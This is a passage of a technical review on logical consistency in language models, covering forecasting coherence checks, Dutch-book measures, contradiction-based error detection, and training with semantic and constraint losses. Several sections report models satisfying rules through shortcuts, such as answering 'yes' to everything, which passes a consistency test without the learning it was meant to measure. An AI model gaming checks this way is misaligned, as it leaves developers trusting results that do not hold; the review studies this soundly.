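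The second area was forecasting. GPT-3.5-turbo's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to more than 0.2 above or below 1 in 52.6% of pairs, compared with 10.9% for GPT-4. The improvement was much smaller on Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A). GPT-3.5-turbo failed that check in 68.6% of cases and GPT-4 in 58.8%. Fluri and colleagues suggest that complex checks may keep exposing errors as models improve. But the failure rates for the two rules are not comparable, because the researchers took the square root of the mismatch on the Bayes' rule check, so a difference of just over 0.04 counted as a failure.

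In the legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then decided again after each suspect's criminal record was changed. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. The two decisions can't be defended together, although either might be reasonable alone. Passing the test wouldn't show that a model's decisions were right, since a model that refused bail to everyone would pass.

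### Betting against a forecaster

Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against a model. If the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and "not A" a probability of 0.5, a trader who sells it a $1 contract on each at those prices collects $1.10 and pays out $1, for a sure gain of $0.10.

This simple gain treats all mismatches of 0.1 alike. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but the mismatch is more serious, because if the 0.89 is right, the other forecast should be 11 times as high. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a dealer who starts from the model's forecasts and changes the prices as the trader buys and sells. For forecasts a and b of an event and its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

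−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The trader's profit is 0.010 for the forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5, and 0.057 for 0.89 and 0.01. In the first case, the trader makes this profit by moving the prices to about 0.55 and 0.45, which are consistent.

Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate, using 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 based on news articles. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table shows four of their ten consistency checks, with failure rates for OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

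| Check | What consistency requires | o1-mini failures, websites | o1-mini failures, news | Correlation, websites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| And | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) is no lower than P(A) or P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
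| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Of these four checks, the conditional check tracked accuracy best on both sets of questions. On the news questions, forecasters that did better on the negation and "or" checks tended to be less accurate. The forecasters came from only eight models, so chance may have affected any single figure. Strong models also tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. A model's error rate on a general knowledge test correlated with its Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten checks. A second measure of inconsistency, based on how much of it random sampling could explain, had higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

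Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found an even closer relationship among 15 newer models. They divided a stock's possible next-day return into four ranges and asked for the probability of every combination of ranges, 14 in all, in separate conversations. One set of answers included 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 for the two together. At those prices, a trader could buy separate bets on the two ranges for a total of 0.7833, sell a single bet covering both for 0.8167, and keep the difference.

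The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. A model that answered 50% to all 14 questions would lose 25 cents. The rankings by consistency and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91, so more consistent models tended to be more accurate. But the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, a small difference in accuracy compared with the hundredfold difference in guaranteed profit.

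The way a tester asks can also greatly change consistency. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B for all 14 probabilities at once, its inconsistency almost disappeared, even though it had no more information about the stock.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) found similar agreement in chess. In *Beyond Accuracy*, they asked six language models to score positions and compared the scores with Stockfish's. On four kinds of paired positions, the models ranked the same by consistency as by accuracy, except that the top two changed places. The researchers had to leave out rotated boards because most models refused to score many of them or gave extreme scores. Averaging over the remaining rotated pairs made GPT-5.1 look the worst, although it gave ordinary scores most often.

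### Why removing a contradiction may not help

Under the 2007 theorem on coherent forecasts, every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative with a lower loss whatever happens. This seems to imply that correcting an inconsistency will always improve accuracy, but accuracy did not reliably improve when Paleka and colleagues tried it with GPT-4o-mini. They generated related questions and replaced each forecast with the trader's consistent price. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but not reliably on other checks.

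The theorem applies to the whole set of forecasts, but a user usually wants only one. The table shows how the squared errors change when the forecasts go from 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.55 and 0.45.

| Outcome | Error on A | Error on "not A" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A happens | 0.160 → 0.2025 | 0.250 → 0.2025 | 0.205 → 0.2025 |
| A doesn't happen | 0.360 → 0.3025 | 0.250 → 0.3025 | 0.305 → 0.3025 |

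The average falls by 0.0025 either way, a quarter of the squared mismatch. But if A happens, the forecast of A itself gets worse.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, provide figures that show this effect on a large scale. They had GPT-5.1 search the web and forecast 1,587 questions, along with related questions such as the opposite of each. Its Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on the opposites, and the average squared mismatch between the two was 0.047. Splitting every mismatch equally would give both the same score:

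(0.152 + 0.176)/2 − 0.047/4 = 0.152.

All of the guaranteed gain would go to the opposite questions, and the originals would be no more accurate than before.

Yuan and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, all the related questions, with GPT-5.1's forecasts and the reasons for each. They trained it to produce new forecasts, using a loss that combined the Brier score with penalties for inconsistency and for moving far from the original forecasts. The table compares this method with versions that lack one part and with some simpler methods. The last column covers probabilities that should add up to 1.

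| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| No penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Ten runs of the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| No reasons | −2.7% | −82% |
| Plain average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

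Yuan and colleagues conclude that the reasons, the related questions and the penalty are all necessary for gains in both accuracy and consistency. For accuracy, their results support the need only for the reasons, since leaving out the penalty or the related questions made no significant difference to the Brier score. The gain in accuracy probably came from a second, trained reading of the evidence rather than from resolving contradictions. The results also give some support to the view that violations are ordinary errors, since training without the penalty still removed about half of the inconsistency.

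### Using contradictions to find unreliable answers

Even if a contradiction doesn't reveal the right answer, it may show which answers to distrust. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested this on problems with known answers. In one problem, several news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from past reports whether one of them, a gazette, is careful or careless. The correct probabilities are 0.258 that the gazette is careful, 0.114 that the plant will close if it is, and 0.374 that the plant will close if it isn't. The overall probability of closure must therefore be

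0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked seven models for each of these numbers in a separate conversation and compared each model's direct answer for the plant with the one implied by its other answers. The gap averaged 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. These two models had very few large gaps, so the table covers the other five. It gives errors in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Near a probability of 50%, an error of 0.4 on this scale is about 10 percentage points.

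| Model | Error of direct answer, small gap | Error of direct answer, large gap | Large gaps, out of 130 | Implied answer closer to the truth when the gap is large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.41 | 1.68 | 25 | 64% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.24 | 1.15 | 20 | 50% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 26 | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.29 | 0.75 | 16 | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 32 | 28% |

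In all seven models, larger gaps between answers came with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Part of this correlation is inevitable, because two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. Some problems were also harder than others, which would increase both gaps and errors. A large gap is still just as useful as a warning to someone who has no answer key.

No general rule can repair the answers, because the implied answer was usually better for Gemini and usually worse for Haiku when the gap was large (last column). Without an answer key, the contradiction alone isn't enough to tell which kind of answer to trust for a given model.

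### Consistent answers that are wrong

The forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the "and" and "or" checks as well as the negation check. It fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. This may be one reason why that check was a better guide to accuracy than the other three. Adding more checks does not entirely solve the problem. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who was certain every stock would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent.

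Real models have a milder form of the first fault. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, by Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths, tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 on 24 pairs of events, 12 about English weather and 12 about politics and society. The models gave probabilities for each event alone and for combinations such as "A and B" and "B but not A". Zhu and Griffiths then combined the answers into expressions that should equal zero, such as

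P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B).

All four models deviated from zero, but the larger ones deviated less. The deviations were greater in expressions that add more probabilities than they subtract, a pattern also found in people. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that models start from coherent probabilities but pull every answer towards 50%. Suppose the underlying values are 0.3 for A, 0.2 for "B but not A" and 0.5 for "A or B", and the model multiplies each by 0.8 and then adds 0.1. Its answers are 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, so the first two minus the third equals 0.10 instead of zero. Random noise in the judgements would explain the pattern equally well.

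If the first explanation is right, the negation check cannot detect this fault. For example, underlying values of 0.3 and 0.7 would become 0.34 and 0.66, which are both wrong but still add up to 1.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can also miss errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* examined wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 further attempts. A standard error-detection method, which treats variation between attempts as a warning, scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Different models seldom shared these repeated errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer. Comparing two models can therefore expose many errors that checking each model's consistency separately would miss.

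## Whether language models can be trained to be consistent

Contradictions can help users spot wrong answers, but it would be better if models did not contradict themselves. Several groups have tried to prevent contradictions by training models on logical rules as well as examples. Their results also help explain why networks violate the rules. If a network starts to obey a rule after being trained on it, and remains as accurate as before, then it was already capable of representing the rule and lacked only the training signal to do so.

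### A loss for a whole rule

The semantic loss of Xu and colleagues, used earlier for the traffic light, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the outputs satisfy a formula. Suppose exactly one of two labels must apply, and a network gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. The rule permits the first label without the second, or the second without the first, so the probability of satisfying it is

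0.6 × (1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5,

and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. Other scores give these results:

| Scores | Probability that exactly one label applies | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

Coherent scores of 0.6 and 0.4 have only a slightly lower loss than incoherent scores of 0.6 and 0.5. Making the scores more confident reduces the loss much further, as in the earlier example of the road user, even if they favor the wrong label. The rule therefore has to be used together with labels or known facts.

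Xu and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant multiplier, only this function meets a short list of requirements for such a loss. Equivalent rules, such as "not both red and green" and "if red, then not green", therefore always have the same loss. Losses based on fuzzy logic can change when someone rewrites a rule in an equivalent form.

The experiments tested the loss on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, with the rule that each picture belongs to exactly one class. The networks were trained on all the training pictures, but in some tests only 100 had labels.

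| Pictures | Labels | Accuracy without the rule | Accuracy with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 100 | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| Digits | All | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Clothing | 100 | 69.5% | 86.7% |
| Clothing | All | 89.9% | 89.8% |

The rule helped greatly when labels were scarce and made little or no difference when they were plentiful, as expected under the ordinary-error view. The rule's logical content may explain little of the gain, since a standard penalty on uncertainty, which contains no rule, reached 96.3% accuracy on the digits with 100 labels.

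Bortolotti and colleagues found something similar in 2026 when they used the semantic loss with rules that language models had written. Where the written rule was equivalent to the correct one, the F1 score rose by at most 0.02 on average. The gains were larger, from 0.11 to 0.15, on tasks with very tight constraints, such as sudoku.

### Rules about animals and plants

*Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) applied the semantic loss to language models. It used BeliefBank, the collection of facts and rules on which Macaw had given contradictory answers. The training set had 1,072 facts about seven things, including an albatross, a daffodil and a computer. The test set had 12,636 facts about 85 other animals and plants.

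A rule about n statements has 2ⁿ combinations of true and false, too many to list when n is large. Calanzone and colleagues therefore use a program that turns each rule into a compact calculation. Take the rule "if an albatross is a bird or breathes, it is an animal", and suppose the model gives the three statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Five of the eight combinations obey the rule, but two cases cover them all:

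- Neither condition holds, so the conclusion can be true or false: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.
- At least one condition holds, so the conclusion must be true: 0.98 × 0.7 = 0.686.

The total is 0.706. For the rules in BeliefBank, preparing the calculation and computing the loss took 2.5 milliseconds.

Their first experiment used a version of Macaw with 770 million weights. Some models learned only from labelled facts, while others also learned from the rules. In the table, "condition facts" are statements in the "if" part of a rule. Consistency is the share of implications the model obeyed among those whose "if" part it accepted.

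| Training | F1 on all test facts | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Condition facts, labels only | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Condition facts, with rules | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 5% of all facts, labels only | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 5% of all facts, with rules | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 75% of all facts, labels only | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 75% of all facts, with rules | 0.95 | 0.98 |

When Macaw was trained only on labelled condition facts, it learned to answer "no" to almost everything, because about 90% of the training facts are false. When the rules were added to the same facts, it scored near-perfectly on things it had not seen in training. Ordinary labels worked just as well once they covered 75% of the facts. Macaw could evidently represent these rules, since it did well with either kind of training.

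The two kinds of training are also closer than they look. Suppose the model gives "a daffodil is a flower" a probability of 0.9 and "a daffodil is mortal" a probability of 0.4. The bare implication rules out only a flower that isn't mortal, so its loss is −log(1 − 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.78. If the training data also state that a daffodil is a flower, only one combination remains, and the loss is

−log(0.9 × 0.4) = −log 0.9 − log 0.4 = 1.02.

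This is the cross-entropy for two true statements. The rule in effect labels "a daffodil is mortal" as true, and an engineer could have got the same label by applying the rule before training.

The test used new animals and plants, but its rules came from the same list of 2,224 general implications. It therefore shows that what a model learns about an albatross can carry over to a cockerel, but it doesn't show that the model's answers will be consistent with an implication missing from the list.

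### Gains on one rule and losses on another

Calanzone and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7B to obey implications, the negation rule, or both. The last column gives perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

| Training | F1 on facts | Implication | Negation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 52.3 |
| Labelled facts | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 116.9 |
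| Negation rule | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 62.2 |
| Implication rule | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 67.2 |
| Both rules | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 62.2 |

Training on implications almost eliminated violations of implication, but consistency on negation fell from 0.34 to 0.01. The model's F1 score of 0.98 means it could tell true statements from false ones, so it must have been giving nearly the same answers with and without the word "not", which nothing in its training penalised.

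Training on both rules gave the best overall balance, but a lower F1 score than training on implication alone. A larger model did not make up for the lack of this training. Llama-2-70B, which has ten times as many weights but was not trained on the rules, scored 0.69 on implication but only 0.13 on negation.

Calanzone and colleagues conclude that their method does not harm fluency, but perplexity rose by 19% to 28%. Their comparison with training on labelled facts is also weak. That training more than doubled perplexity and made the model worse at judging facts, which suggests a poorly tuned baseline more than a limit on what models can learn from labels. The Macaw results, where training on labels worked well, are better evidence on this question.

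The average of 0.48 for the negation rule combines very different scores for different answer words. Calanzone and colleagues trained the model with two pairs of answer words and tested it with four. It scored 0.92 with "true" or "false" and 1.00 with "yes" or "no", but 0.01 with "correct" or "incorrect" and 0.00 with "right" or "wrong". The model had learned to give opposite answers in some formats, but had learned nothing general about negation. The scores of the model trained on both rules varied much less, from 0.76 to 0.91.

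In another experiment, the model was trained on both rules for six broad categories, such as dogs and boats, and tested on 432 narrower ones. Consistency rose from 0.41 to 0.80 on implications and from 0.26 to 0.42 on negations, but fell from 0.84 to 0.59 on contrapositives, such as "if it is not an animal, it is not a dog".

### Obeying a rule without learning it

A model can satisfy a rule trivially, by giving answers that never test it. The sentence classifiers retrained with a symmetry loss partly did this by predicting far fewer contradictions. A language model can do it by answering "yes" to everything if the test contains only implications between true statements.

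A model can pass Calanzone and colleagues' last test by answering "yes" to everything, because the test uses 302 chains of scientific reasoning in which every statement is true. In the yes-or-no format, the model trained on implications obeyed 99% of the steps, but it answered "yes" to 2,557 of the 2,635 statements and never answered "no". The model trained only on negation also obeyed 99%, in the same way. The untrained model said "no" only six times, but more than half of its replies were neither "yes" nor "no". Much of the apparent gain in logic may therefore come from giving valid replies more often.

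Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that retrained the sentence classifiers, studied the problem in image classifiers in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*. They removed the label from every handwritten 6 and instead gave the network the rule that a picture is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. The last three columns of the table cover only pictures of a 6.

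| Training | Accuracy on all digits | Rule satisfied | "If" part false | "Then" part true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 89.4% | 27.4% | 27.4% | 0.0% |
| Semantic loss | 85.5% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 98.8% | 98.9% | 49.7% | 97.7% |

The semantic loss made the network satisfy the rule 97% of the time, but the network did not recognise a single 6. It learned to stop classifying the rotated picture as a 9. Accuracy also fell, including from 75.4% to 48.7% on digits from another collection.

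A hypothetical example shows why the network does this. Suppose it gives "the rotated picture is a 9" a probability of 0.7 and "the picture is a 6" a probability of 0.01, since no training label has ever been a 6. Training changes each probability by shifting an underlying score, and a small shift changes 0.7 much more than it changes 0.01. Training therefore pushes the network about 30 times as strongly to lower the probability of the 9 as to raise the probability of the 6.

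Li and colleagues rewrite the rule as "the rotated picture is not a 9, or the picture is a 6" and give each half its own cost:

loss for the rule = w × cost of "not a 9" + (1 − w) × cost of "a 6".

Training adjusts the weight w along with the network, so it can learn which half should be true for a given picture. The rule's loss is also part of the same probability model as the ordinary loss, so nobody has to choose how much the rule counts.

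This worked well on the digits, but it does not prevent the shortcut. Once w has settled, the loss equals the smaller of the two penalties, and a false "if" part still brings that to zero. Even in the successful run, the network failed to recognize about half of the rotated 6s as 9s, compared with about a quarter before. Tests of whether a model has learned a rule should therefore report how often the "if" part and the "then" part are each true, as Li and colleagues do.

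### Training on varied questions

Training on ordinary labels can also make models more consistent if the questions are varied enough. Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, fine-tuned language models to judge single facts and combinations of facts joined by "and" or "or", with relevant information supplied in the prompt. The models became more consistent and more accurate without a constraint loss.

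The rise in accuracy matters because a model can easily be consistent on the combinations without judging the facts correctly. A model that labels every fact and every combination of facts as true never breaks the rules for "and" and "or". It breaks only the rule for negation, which requires opposite answers for a fact and its negation.

The result has two limitations. In the main datasets, Ghosh and colleagues negated a fact by swapping in a false answer, such as by changing "Paris is in France" to "Paris is in Germany", so the models had little practice with the word "not". Longer training also lowered scores on two standard tests of general knowledge and common sense.

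### Repairing the answers afterwards

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and corrects its answers, as the BeliefBank researchers did with hand-written rules. ConCoRD, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2022, does not need anyone to write the rules:

1. The language model answers a set of related questions.
2. A second network, trained on natural language inference, judges which answers support or contradict one another.
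3. A solver, a conventional program that searches for the best combination of answers, changes some of them to reduce the conflicts.

In Calanzone and colleagues' comparison, ConCoRD raised Macaw's consistency from 0.83 to 0.91 and its F1 score from 0.81 to 0.91. Macaw's original answers must have contained enough correct information to outweigh many of the mistakes. Training on condition facts and rules raised consistency to 0.99 and F1 to 0.96, but that model was trained on the same list of rules that the test used, whereas ConCoRD had to infer the relations with a second network. That network can make mistakes, and classifiers of its kind often give a different answer about whether two sentences contradict each other when the order of the sentences is reversed.

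Repairing a model's answers takes extra time whenever the model is used. ConCoRD took 3,669 seconds on the test, compared with 2,405 for the retrained model. The solver also processes only one batch of answers at a time, so it can make the answers within a batch agree, but the same question may receive a different answer in another batch.

### Limits for open-ended language

Someone has to write the rules for a constraint loss, and a model trained on a wrong rule learns wrong answers. In one of Calanzone and colleagues' examples, an albatross can fly because it is a bird, but the same reasoning gives the wrong answer for a penguin, which is in their test set. A language model can write the rules instead, but one formula written this way in Bortolotti and colleagues' tests allowed only 2% of the combinations that the correct rule allows, which excluded most of the labels in the training data.

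A model trained to satisfy a checker based on formal logic could give answers that are consistent but misleading. If every patient in a trial recovered, "some patients recovered" is true, but a reader will probably infer that others did not. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, a 2026 position paper, argues that such checkers miss misleading claims because people can infer things that a statement does not logically imply.

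Finding related statements to train on is also difficult. A training loss that enforces a logical rule applies only to statements that someone has grouped together, and 10,000 statements form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples. BeliefBank makes the search easy because all its statements have the same simple form. In ordinary conversation, an answer may conflict with one given weeks earlier, in different words and on a different subject.

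Free text also makes the loss hard to compute. A yes-or-no question needs only one probability, and Calanzone and colleagues can multiply the probabilities for separate questions. In a paragraph, the probability of each word depends on all the words before it, so an exact calculation would have to add up the probabilities of every paragraph that obeys the rule. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023) approximates this sum by generating one text and considering only small variations on it. The method improved accuracy and consistency on structured tasks and made GPT-2 produce less toxic text, but it penalises only violations near the texts the model generates.

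Training a model on one rule can make it worse at following another, so Calanzone and colleagues advise developers to train on the rules that matter for the intended task, or on all the rules together if in doubt. This is practical for a model with a narrow purpose, but the developer of a general assistant cannot list every rule its answers should obey.

Finally, a low training loss does not guarantee that a network follows every rule. In another of Li and colleagues' experiments, a network predicted the shortest distance between points on a map of connected places. The distance from A to B should equal the distance from B to A, and no direct distance should exceed the distance through a third point. Training with their method raised the share of satisfied rules from 43.9% to 69.0% and reduced the average error, but almost a third of the rules were still broken. An earlier method reached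 65.3% and increased the error. A developer who needs to be certain that the rules hold still has to constrain the network's output or add a checker.
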